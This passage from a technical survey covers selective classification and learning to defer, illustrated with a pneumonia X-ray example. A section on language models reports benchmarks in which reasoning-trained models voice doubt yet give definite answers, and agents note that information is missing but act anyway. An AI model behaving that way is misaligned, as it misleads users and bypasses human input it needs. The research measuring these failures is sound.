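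3. Train a small network to predict that number from the classifier's features, using squared error.
4. Copy the layers that compute the features and adjust the copy as well. The original stays frozen, so the classifier's answers do not change.

The target in step 2 equals the highest class probability when the answer is right and is lower when the answer is wrong. If the target is above 1/2, the answer is right, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer is wrong. With two classes, the target therefore separates right answers from wrong ones completely. ConfidNet has to predict the target because a hospital cannot compute it for a new patient, whose diagnosis is unknown.

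Using the true-class probability as the target also helps with the shortage of errors to learn from, because it distinguishes narrow mistakes from bad ones, which a right-or-wrong label does not. On CIFAR-10, replacing it with right-or-wrong labels lowered average precision at finding errors from 49.9% to 48.0%. ConfidNet was trained on the classifier's own training images. Training it on a held-out tenth of the data instead lowered precision on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 57% to 33%, because so small a sample contained very few errors. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right on 96% of training images but only 66% of held-out ones, held-out data worked slightly better.

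Corbière and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The next table gives their results in percent. Random scores would give 50.

| Score | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 97.13 | 93.20 | 91.53 | 85.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.15 | 92.85 | 92.08 | 86.09 |
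| Trust Score | 97.52 | 92.16 | 88.47 | 84.17 |
| ConfidNet | 97.83 | 93.44 | 92.12 | 86.28 |

ConfidNet performs best on all four datasets, but it beats the highest class probability, which requires nothing extra, by less than one point. Trust Score helps on the simplest dataset but loses three points on CIFAR-10.

### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. Among images with a score of 0.8, the model should be right on 80%. The usual summary is expected calibration error. With cases grouped by score, it is the average absolute difference between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size.

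Calibration has no effect when a rejector applies one threshold that the engineer sets on labelled cases. If the rejector squared every score, the engineer would square the threshold too, and the system would accept the same images. A perfectly calibrated score can also be useless for rejection. A model that is right on 90% of images and gives every image a score of 0.9 is calibrated, but the rejector cannot use those scores to tell errors from correct predictions.

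The best order runs from the case most likely to be right to the one least likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is right on input x are

**P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [p(x | right) / p(x | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]**

The last factor is the same for every case, so a rejector can rank cases by the first ratio alone. *Know When to Abstain* also starts from a likelihood ratio test and uses it to explain several existing scores within one framework.

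The standard method of calibration, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. This cannot change how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes, and it rarely does when there are three or more. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example where it does, with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. Their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the second case then ranks higher.

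Some other calibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives all scores in a range the same value, so the rejector has to choose among the tied cases at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning and vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class differently. They cite experiments from 2024 in which such methods consistently made the ranking worse. Rabanser's earlier thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), had listed vector scaling and a form of binning among the ways to improve it.

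Calibration matters when the system compares the score with some other quantity. If the hospital derives a threshold of 0.80 from costs, without tuning it on labelled cases, then the model has to be right on 80% of the images it scores at 0.80. Deferral also needs calibrated scores, because it compares the model's confidence with the radiologist's accuracy minus the cost of consulting. Suppose the model gives 0.95 to images that it gets right 85% of the time, the radiologist is right on 92% of them, and consulting costs 0.05. The deferral rule compares 0.95 with 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87 and keeps the images, but it should defer them because the model's actual accuracy is only 0.85. Moving one threshold cannot correct this in general, because the radiologist's accuracy varies from image to image.

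### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold in advance, applies it to fresh labelled X-rays, and finds that the model is right on all 300 images it accepts. The true error rate on accepted images could still be above zero. If it were b, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − b)<sup>300</sup>, which equals 0.05 when b = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup>, or 0.99%. An error rate above about 1% would therefore give no errors less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

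With e errors among n accepted cases, the limit b is the solution of

**Σ<sub>j=0..e</sub> C(n, j) b<sup>j</sup> (1 − b)<sup>n−j</sup> = δ**

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, 0.05 in the example. With three errors in 300 cases, the observed error rate is 1%, but the limit is about 2.6%.

The hospital would rather search for the threshold that accepts the most images, but searching weakens the evidence. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of looking better than it is by more than the limit allows, and the search tends to pick thresholds that look good. If ten thresholds are each tested on a separate sample, the chance that at least one looks better than it is by that much is up to about 40%. If they are tested on the same sample, these errors tend to occur together, so the chance is usually lower, but the only general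 guarantee is that it is at most 50%, the sum of the ten individual chances.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, corrects for this. It takes a finished classifier, any confidence score, m labelled cases, a target error rate and an allowed failure probability δ.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold and accept every case at or above it.
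3. Count the errors among the accepted cases and compute the limit b, using δ divided by the number of search steps, log<sub>2</sub> m rounded up, in place of δ.
4. If b is below the target, continue in the half with lower scores, to accept more cases. Otherwise continue in the half with higher scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the steps run out, then return the last threshold with its limit.

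The true selective risk is no higher than the returned limit, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled cases. The theorem holds however good or bad the score is. But a poor score may result in low coverage or a limit far from the target, so the engineer has to check the returned limit.

For 1,000 labelled X-rays, the search takes ten steps, and each step gets a δ of 0.005. Zero errors in 300 accepted cases then support an upper limit of 1.75% on the error rate. A 1% limit requires 528 accepted cases without an error, compared with 299 for a threshold fixed in advance. Even this correction may be slightly too small, because the published proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed, although the labels determine which thresholds the search tests. A hospital with enough data can avoid the problem by searching on half of the labelled cases and testing the chosen threshold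 once on the other half.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with a δ of 0.001 and the highest class probability as the score. Without rejection, their CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 6.5%. With a target of 1%, the algorithm accepted 79% of the test images, and the error rate on those was 0.92%. It accepted far fewer images on harder tasks, even with a 2% target: 21% on CIFAR-100, and 26% on ImageNet with their better network. In every experiment, the error rate on test images stayed below the limit the algorithm returned.

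The guarantee applies to the average error rate over accepted cases, so the rate for one group can be much higher. If children are 5% of the accepted patients and the model errs on 10% of the children, an error rate of 0.5% on adults still gives an average just under 1%. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, so it no longer holds when the scanner changes.

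### A threshold for each class

One threshold can produce very different error rates for different answers. Of the 24 errors among the hospital's 800 accepted images, 7 might be among 700 answers of "no pneumonia" and 17 among 100 answers of "pneumonia". The selective risk would then be 3% overall, but 1% for the first answer and 17% for the second. The hospital can set a separate threshold for each predicted answer, raising the one for "pneumonia" and perhaps lowering the other. It can't set thresholds by true class because it doesn't know the true class when the image arrives.

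Separate thresholds for each class bring no gain if the probabilities are right and all errors cost the same, because Chow's rule then applies the same threshold to every answer. They are useful when the scores are more inflated for one class than for another, or when some errors cost more than others. When error costs differ, each answer has its own rescaled cost of rejection, which is the cost of rejection divided by the cost of the error that answer risks. If a rejection costs 0.2, a missed pneumonia 2 and a false alarm 0.5, the rescaled cost is 0.1 for "no pneumonia" and 0.4 for "pneumonia". The system should then answer "no pneumonia" only above a probability of 0.9, but can answer "pneumonia" above 0.6.

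Setting more thresholds takes more labelled data. To be 95% confident that both answers have error rates of at most 1%, the hospital could allow a 2.5% chance of being wrong about each. Even with both thresholds fixed in advance, it would then need 368 accepted cases for each answer, with no errors among them. If only one X-ray in ten leads to an accepted answer of "pneumonia", the hospital would have to label about 3,700 X-rays. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work.

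### Where the gap to an ideal rejector comes from

An ideal rejector would accept all the model's correct answers before any wrong one. If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays, the ideal accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to 90%, and above that it is 0.9 divided by the coverage. The hospital's actual accuracy at 80% coverage is 97%, so the gap is 3 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot trace this gap to five sources:

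**gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + residual slack**

- **Bayes noise** is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases, because the input does not determine the answer.
- **Approximation error** is the model's additional error on those cases compared with the best possible classifier.
- **Ranking error** is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average chance of being right over the best selection of the same size, minus the average over the actual selection.
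- **Statistical noise** comes from measuring on a limited number of cases and shrinks with the square root of that number.
- **Residual slack** covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

These definitions follow the paper's verbal descriptions rather than its printed formula for approximation error. That formula compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that the true answer is positive. The two are equal whenever the model answers "positive", so the formula gives zero for every false alarm.

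The five terms add up to more than the measured gap. Bayes noise and approximation error together equal the selective risk, which is at least as large as the gap because ideal accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and the ranking error adds to that. The terms also affect one another, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge, since a larger network often improves both its answers and their ranking. The inequality is more useful as a checklist of possible causes, which experiments can vary one at a time.

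*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports such experiments on CIFAR-100. Each cell in the table below gives the gap averaged over all coverage levels, followed by the expected calibration error. Self-adaptive training revises the labels of doubtful examples during training. The ensemble has five networks.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
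| With temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the small network's calibration error but left its gap almost unchanged. The ensemble narrowed the gap for all three networks. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 narrowed the gap more than any change of score did, from 0.086 to 0.033. The methods in the last two rows also involve different training or additional networks, which can change the answers as well as their order, so the improvement doesn't come only from better ranking.

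Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern in language models answering multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Google's Gemma 3 had an average gap of 0.107 with 4 billion parameters and 0.082 with 12 billion. They also sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. This measure does not isolate Bayes noise, because it mixes faulty or ambiguous questions with ones that are merely difficult.

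Ranking error is hard to measure directly because nobody knows each prediction's true chance of being right. The researchers tested for it by training a small network to predict errors from the classifier's features, much as ConfidNet does. If the network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score doesn't use. On CIFAR-10, the network had almost no advantage. On CIFAR-100, it had a clear advantage over the highest class probability, with or without temperature scaling, but little over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On a dataset of car models, the ensemble was the only method over which it had little advantage. A team can run this test on its own model before switching to an ensemble.

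### High confidence far from the training data

The experiments on familiar images don't show what happens in case C, the X-ray from the unfamiliar scanner with a stated probability of 0.96. Suppose a model uses a single measurement x. In the training data, healthy patients have values between −2 and −1, and pneumonia patients have values between 1 and 2. After training, the logit for pneumonia exceeds the other logit by 2x. The probability of pneumonia is then 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. At x = 10, far from any training example, it is 0.999999998, because the model uses the slope it learned from values between −2 and 2 outside that range too.

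Many image networks behave similarly because they are piecewise linear. Far enough out in a given direction, the logits change linearly, so the difference between the top two usually grows with distance and the highest class probability approaches 1. An ensemble helps only if its members extrapolate differently. For example, five models with slopes between 1.5 and 2.5 would all be almost certain at x = 10. A learned error predictor also has no training examples that far out.

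Trust Score does better in this example. The unfamiliar patient at x = 10 is 11 units from the nearest healthy patient and 8 from the nearest pneumonia patient, which gives a score of about 1.4. An ambiguous patient at x = 0.2 scores 1.5. A typical pneumonia patient, 2.5 units from the nearest healthy patient and 0.1 from the nearest other pneumonia patient, scores 25. A single threshold can therefore withhold predictions for both the unfamiliar patient and the ambiguous one.

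On real images, the distances are usually between features that the network learned in order to separate the classes. These features may omit what makes an image unusual, or represent a scanner's artefact as a sign of pneumonia. The image then lands among ordinary ones, and no distance in that space reveals the problem. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compared 20 scores on deliberately corrupted CIFAR-100 images. For one network, the average gap was 0.106 with the highest class probability and 0.100 with Trust Score. On the group of corruptions where the highest class probability did worst, Trust Score reduced the gap from 0.169 to 0.149. These gains are modest, and the earlier measurements on uncorrupted images showed a loss. A hospital that expects new scanners has reason to keep a separate novelty filter as well, preferably one that does not use the classifier's features.

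### Language models that abstain or ask for help

A language model can also decline to answer by writing "I don't know" or asking a question. Strictly, rejection is then one of the model's own outputs. But a reasoning model writes out its working before its final answer, so it can use any uncertainty expressed there to decide whether to decline, much as a dependent rejector would.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked necessary details, and others rested on false premises or had no known answer. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Another language model judged whether it had abstained, and was right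 on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The share ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions without known answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Meta's Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in the two models that Kirichenko and colleagues could compare with their originals. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the same training improves accuracy. For one of the two models, allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy further, while abstention stayed flat or declined. The models' written reasoning often contained expressions of doubt before a definite final answer. The researchers suspect that the reward used in training is the cause. If a correct final answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know"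 both score zero, then a rejection is penalized as much as an error. This corresponds to c = 1 in Chow's rule, which then never rejects. Telling the models when to abstain improved the results, though the researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. A rejector that reads the model's internal state could therefore catch some of the unsolvable problems that the model answers anyway.

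The problem persists in newer tests of agents, which take actions such as editing files or ordering goods. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced task descriptions with an unintelligible placeholder and let models either act or ask what the task was. Some responses acknowledged that the information was missing but acted anyway. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents completed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information, but 4–24% when some was missing and they had to decide whether to ask a human for it. The benchmark's score penalises needless questions as well as missed ones, so an agent cannot do well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on that score improved its questions and helped it complete more tasks, including in domains it was not trained on. The low completion rates are therefore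 at least partly due to what developers have trained models to do.

Agents do much better with explicit rules for when they must ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on when to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. With explicit rules, the models chose correctly 97–100% of the time, weighting each type of case equally. They did worse when the instructions left their authority unclear. A plain "yes" from the human settled simple requests for permission 97.5% of the time, but was far less reliable after mixed questions.

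## What changes when one model learns both to predict and to reject?

With joint training, the predictor does not have to do well on cases the system will reject. This can improve its answers on the remaining cases, whereas a rejector added to a finished model cannot improve that model's answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to an exam with ten questions, each on a different topic, from which students choose five to answer. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics has more time for each than one who prepares all ten.

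### A boundary that moves

Suppose a classifier uses one measurement, x, from each X-ray and predicts pneumonia whenever x is above a boundary. The hospital has 1,000 labelled images, and x takes four different values across them.

| x | Healthy | Pneumonia | Errors with boundary at 3.4 | Errors with boundary at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 140 |
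| 4 | 0 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 120 | 140 |

If the classifier has to answer every image, the best boundary is between 3 and 4, with an error rate of 12%. The mostly healthy images at x = 3 keep it there, even though it misclassifies all 60 images at x = 2. If the system can reject the 200 mixed images at x = 3 and does so, the old boundary leaves 60 errors among the 800 accepted images, a selective risk of 7.5%, while moving the boundary to 1.5 removes all of them.

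A rejector added afterwards can partly compensate for the old boundary by rejecting more images. With a rejection cost c of 0.2, the total losses are:

- **120** with no rejection.
- **100** if the boundary stays at 3.4 and the system rejects the images closest to it, at x = 3 (60 errors plus 200 × 0.2).
- **52** if the boundary stays at 3.4 and the system rejects the images at both x = 2 and x = 3. No other rejector does better with this boundary.
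- **40** if the boundary moves to 1.5 and the system rejects only the images at x = 3.

Of the 60 points between the second figure and the last, a better rejector accounts for 48 and moving the boundary for 12.

Moving the boundary helps only because the classifier is so simple. A classifier that could choose its answer separately for each value of x would already be right at 1, 2 and 4, and rejecting x = 3 afterwards would also give a loss of 40. More generally, joint training cannot improve on Chow's rule when the predictor's probabilities are right, because the rule is then optimal. Joint training can help when the predictor is too limited, or has too little data, to be right everywhere.

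### Support vector machines with a reject band

A support vector machine computes a score f(x) whose sign is its answer. If y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy, y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right. Ordinary training minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). The ideal score under this loss is +1 whenever pneumonia is more likely than not, whether its probability is 0.55 or 0.95, so a threshold on the score does little to separate uncertain cases from confident ones. Fumera and Roli (2002), in *Support Vector Machines with Embedded Reject Option*, argued that training must determine the reject region. Their machine learns two parallel boundaries and rejects inputs that fall between them.

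Hendrickx and colleagues also describe training several classifiers that give the classes different priorities. One might avoid missed pneumonia and another false alarms, and the system rejects images on which they disagree. However, boundaries fitted separately can cross, and the method doesn't define what to do beyond the crossing. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (Sousa and Cardoso, 2010) adapts the data replication method to rejection. This method copies the training data, adds a coordinate that marks each copy, and fits one standard two-class classifier to all the copies. A flat boundary in the enlarged space gives parallel boundaries in the original one, so they cannot cross.

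Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, started from the same costs as Chow's rule, for a system that rejects when the score is between −δ and δ. The cost jumps at the edges of this band, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so they replaced it with a convex surrogate loss. With z = y·f(x), the surrogate is

**φ(z) = 1 − z(1 − c)/c if z < 0; 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1; 0 if z ≥ 1**

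This loss differs from the hinge loss only in its steeper slope for wrong answers, which is 4 when c = 0.2. The effect is easiest to see for an image that has pneumonia with probability p.

1. A score of +1 costs 0 if the patient has pneumonia and 5 if not, so 5(1 − p) on average.
2. A score of −1 costs 5p on average.
3. A score of 0 costs 1 in either case.
4. A score of 0 is therefore cheapest when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, which is exactly where Chow's rule rejects.

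For the ambiguous X-ray B, with p = 0.55, scores of +1, −1 and 0 have expected losses of 2.25, 2.75 and 1, so the best score is 0, in the middle of the reject band. Under the ordinary hinge loss, the best score would be +1, with an expected loss of 0.90. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that their surrogate is consistent. With δ = 1/2, the system's true loss exceeds its minimum by at most 2c times the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its own minimum.

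Hendrickx and colleagues classify reject-band machines as integrated. But when the two boundaries are parallel, the band is used just like thresholds on the score in a dependent rejector, except that training has shaped the score for this purpose.

In *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008) extended the surrogate to unequal costs, which give each answer its own threshold. They reasoned that the estimated probabilities need to be accurate only near these two thresholds.

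Grandvalet and colleagues' experiments give little support for the special loss, though. On four small medical datasets, an ordinary support vector machine with a reject band tuned afterwards had about the same average loss. On liver data, for example, it misclassified 27.4% of cases and rejected 3.3%, while Bartlett and Wegkamp's rule misclassified 15.4% and rejected 34.5%. At a rejection cost of 0.45, the loss per 100 cases was 28.9 for the ordinary machine and 30.9 for Bartlett and Wegkamp's rule. Grandvalet and colleagues point out that the equal error costs they used in these tests favour the simple method.

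### Rejecting cases away from the boundary

In the example with four values of x, a reject band cannot reach the lowest loss even if training chooses its position and width. The best band covers x = 2 and x = 3 and has a loss of 52. The lowest loss is 40, from a solution that rejects x = 3 but accepts x = 2, which is closer to the boundary at 1.5.

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, use a similar one-dimensional case to show that thresholding the best predictor's score can be suboptimal. With an unrestricted choice of predictors, the ideal reject region is a band of low confidence. With a restricted choice, such as straight boundaries, it can lie elsewhere. They therefore train two functions together, a predictor h, whose sign is the answer, and a rejector r, which accepts when r(x) is above zero. Their main surrogate loss is

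**max{ 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 }**

The first term is large when the system accepts a case that h gets wrong. Training can reduce it by correcting h or by lowering r. The second term grows as r falls, so it penalises rejection. With c = 0.2, the best pair of scores for answering "pneumonia" is h = 2.6 and r = 0.6, with an expected loss of 2.6(1 − p). The best pair for rejecting is h = 0 and r = −0.96, with a loss of 0.52. Both are 2.6 times the true expected losses, which are 1 − p for answering and 0.2 for rejecting, so minimising the surrogate leads to the right choice.

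Cortes and colleagues compared this method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss on seven standard datasets at c = 0.25. The method had a lower loss on six, and on five the difference was statistically significant. On a dataset of skin colours, the average loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. On the liver data, the loss was slightly higher, at 0.248 against 0.236, and the method rejected 98% of cases; rejecting all of them would give a loss of 0.25. The experiments did not include an equally flexible rejector trained after the predictor, so they don't show how much of the gain came from training the two together. *Boosting with Abstention* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) applied the same idea to boosting, which combines many simple classifiers. Each round adds a predictor and an abstention function as a pair.

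The predictor h and the rejector r are trained together, but at prediction time r receives only the input. Because r does not use h's output, it is a separate rejector in terms of data flow, like Asif and Minhas's, and can run before the predictor.

### SelectiveNet's coverage target

Geifman and El-Yaniv built a neural network that takes a target coverage instead of a rejection cost. A shared body computes features from the image, and three outputs use them. The prediction output gives the answer. The selection output gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the network accepts the image if g is above 0.5. The auxiliary output also predicts the answer, but only during training.

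The loss for the prediction and selection outputs is

**Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ · max(0, target − average g)²**

where ℓᵢ is the prediction loss on training image i. The first part is the selective risk, with each image counted in proportion to g. On its own, it would reward the network for accepting only a few easy images. The second part therefore penalises coverage below the target. With their λ of 32, a target of 80% and an average g of 70%, the penalty is 0.32.

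The total objective averages this loss and the auxiliary output's ordinary loss on all images. Without the auxiliary loss, the network concentrates on a fraction of the images before it has learned useful features. It then tends to settle on the wrong subset and overfit to it.

Coverage on new images still misses the target. A network trained for 75% coverage of the CIFAR-10 photographs accepted 80% of the test images. Engineers can correct this by setting the cut-off on g at the right percentile of its scores on held-out images, which don't need labels.

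With this correction, SelectiveNet had a lower selective risk than a threshold on the highest class probability in nearly every test. On photographs of cats and dogs at 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.68% for the threshold. There was no difference on house numbers at 95% coverage. SelectiveNet also works when the answer is a quantity, so there are no class probabilities to threshold. Its mean squared error in predicting the strength of concrete was 30.5 at 80% coverage, compared with 35.5 for Monte Carlo dropout.

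### Deep Gamblers and the option not to bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as betting on a horse race. A gambler divides some money between the horses and a reserve. The race multiplies the money on the winner by a payoff o, the reserve keeps its value, and the other bets are lost. The network likewise has one output for each class and an additional one for the reserve, and the softmax makes them add up to 1. The loss on a training image is

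**−log(o · p<sub>y</sub> + p<sub>reserve</sub>)**

where p<sub>y</sub> is the share placed on the true class. The payoff has to be between 1 and the number of classes. Below 1, betting never pays, and above the number of classes, spreading the money evenly over all the horses beats keeping it.

With two classes and a payoff of 1.6, betting is worthwhile only if the more likely class has a probability above 1/1.6, or 0.625. If the stated probabilities are right, the best reserve is 100% for the ambiguous X-ray B (0.55), 40% for D (0.85) and 8% for the clear-cut A (0.97). Some money stays in reserve even for A because the logarithm makes a total loss infinitely bad. In use, the system rejects images whose reserve is above a threshold, which engineers can move to change the coverage.

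The next table gives error rates on accepted CIFAR-10 images, in percent. All three methods use the same type of network.

| Coverage | Highest class probability | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Deep Gamblers did best at 80% coverage and above, but it also made fewer errors before rejecting anything, so its advantage doesn't come only from better rejection. At 70% coverage, it was no better than rejecting by the highest class probability. The absolute differences are small, and SelectiveNet's advantage at 70% is about 7 errors in 7,000 accepted images.

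In the two-class calculation above, the reserve adds little information because it simply rises as the highest class probability falls. Liu and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from training with this loss, which teaches the network features that make the classes easier to separate. Dietterich similarly concludes, in the lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, that joint training gives better results because it focuses the classifier on the cases it will answer. Later experiments, covered with the direct comparisons of placements, tested whether the benefit comes from the trained reject output.

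A low payoff can also make training fail. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with payoffs below 6.3 learned to reject everything. An untrained network is right on about one image in ten, so at a payoff of 2.2 each unit it bets returns 0.22 on average, which is less than the unit it keeps by not betting. Training with the ordinary classification loss for the first 100 passes through the data, then switching to the betting loss, fixed this. The results in the table use this schedule with a payoff of 2.2.

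### Newer losses that leave the predictor fixed

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still uses the Deep Gamblers loss, with a fixed rule that accepts an image if the highest class share times the payoff exceeds the reserve. With two classes and a payoff of 1.6, the ideal network would accept an image if its more likely class had a probability above 0.77.

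Another recent line of work avoids retraining the predictor. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) builds on abstention methods from 2024 and 2026 that start from an "ideal distribution", a reweighted version of the data in which cases that the fixed predictor handles well are more common. The basic version weights each case in proportion to exp(−expected loss/γ), where γ controls how far the reweighting may go. With γ = 0.5, a case with a 5% chance of error gets a weight of 0.90 and one with a 45% chance gets 0.41, before rescaling. The system rejects cases whose weight is below a cut-off. Because the weight falls as the expected loss rises, this gives Chow's rule.

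The 2026 paper extends the approach to cover deferral by comparing the predictor's ideal distribution with the expert's. Soen and colleagues keep the predictor fixed because retraining a large pretrained model can be too expensive, and because users should be able to change how often the system defers without full retraining.

### Retraining and inspection

The hospital has to know the cost of a rejection, c, before training a model with Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss. If c changes from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss's slope for wrong answers changes from 4 to 9, and engineers have to retrain the model. If they used a threshold on a finished model's probabilities instead, they would only have to raise it from 0.8 to 0.9.

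Changing the coverage target after training is less of a problem if the change is small. On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet trained for 80% coverage and then adjusted to 90% had an error rate of 2.40%, compared with 2.43% for a network trained for 90%. When a network trained for 90% was adjusted to 70%, its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70% and 0.42% for rejection based on the highest class probability.

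These results only partly support the exam analogy. If preparing for a particular set of cases fully explained the gains, the network trained for 80% coverage should have the lowest error rate at 80%. Its error rate at that coverage was 0.86%, compared with 0.84% and 0.79% for the networks trained for 85% and 90%. The differences are within the margin of error, but they show no sign of an advantage from training for the exact target.

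Rejection and prediction are also hard to inspect separately, because they affect each other during training. Suppose the hospital retrains its model and rejections rise from 20% to 30%. The new features may suit the old images less well, the reject output may have become easier to trigger, or both. If the hospital instead adjusts only a threshold, the predictor's answers don't change and don't need to be validated again.

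The model's answers on rejected images may also become less useful. Geifman and El-Yaniv mapped SelectiveNet's features and found that the classes were poorly separated among the rejected images, probably because the network had not used its capacity on them. On a day with too few radiologists, the hospital could not safely fall back on the model's answers for those images.

### X-rays B and C

All of these designs can learn to reject the ambiguous X-ray B, because any answer to images like it is often wrong, and rejecting them incurs a smaller penalty on average. These losses don't account for whether the radiologist would do any better on B, unlike the deferral losses that include the human's answers.

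X-ray C, which came from the unfamiliar scanner, has no such protection. No training image resembles it, so the loss never rewarded the model for rejecting similar images.

One experiment seems to suggest otherwise, but its unfamiliar test points were also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two overlapping clusters of points, centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and tested it with a third cluster around (5, −5), which lies on the extension of the ideal boundary between the first two. Deep Gamblers rejected the new cluster about as readily as points near the boundary, while a threshold on entropy rejected it only after rejecting most other points. Unlike the new cluster, C is far from the boundary, since the model gives it a probability of 0.96.

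Engineers can add unusual images to the training data and label them "reject", as in some systems that Hendrickx and colleagues survey. A model trained this way on images from the new scanner would learn to reject C, but might not reject an image from the next unfamiliar scanner. The survey also describes an integrated design that needs no such examples. It fits a closed boundary around each class, and rejects images that fall inside two boundaries as ambiguous and images that fall inside none as novel. B would fall inside both the pneumonia and the healthy boundary. C would fall outside both, provided that the features reflect what the new scanner changed.

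## How does a model learn when a human would do better?

In learning to defer, the training data also contains the human's past answers, so the penalty for deferring a case can be the human's actual error instead of a fixed amount. A system can then learn to make its own predictions on images like the ambiguous X-ray B, where the radiologist does no better than the model.

### The true deferral loss

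Each training example consists of an input x, the true answer y and the human's answer m. If r(x) = 1 sends the case to the human, the true deferral loss is the average over all cases of

**1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}**

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the error rate of the model and the human together, such as the hospital's overall 6.4%. A consultation cost k simply adds k for every deferred case.

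Training a neural network means making many small changes to its weights. A small change usually alters none of the network's decisions, so the error count stays the same and can't be used to tell which changes would help. Madras and colleagues therefore used a loss that changes smoothly. Their network outputs a probability of deferral, and the loss on each example is the model's loss times the probability of keeping the case, plus the human's loss times the probability of deferring it. Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of this on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert, and the network learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images kept falling towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so keeping the case eventually gave the lower loss every time.

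### An additional output for deferral

Mozannar and Sontag's own network has one score for each class and one for deferral, and the system follows the highest score. The softmax turns all these scores into shares s that add up to 1. The surrogate loss is

**−log s<sub>y</sub> − 1{m = y} · log s<sub>defer</sub>**

The first term rewards the true class on every example. The second rewards deferral whenever the human was right.

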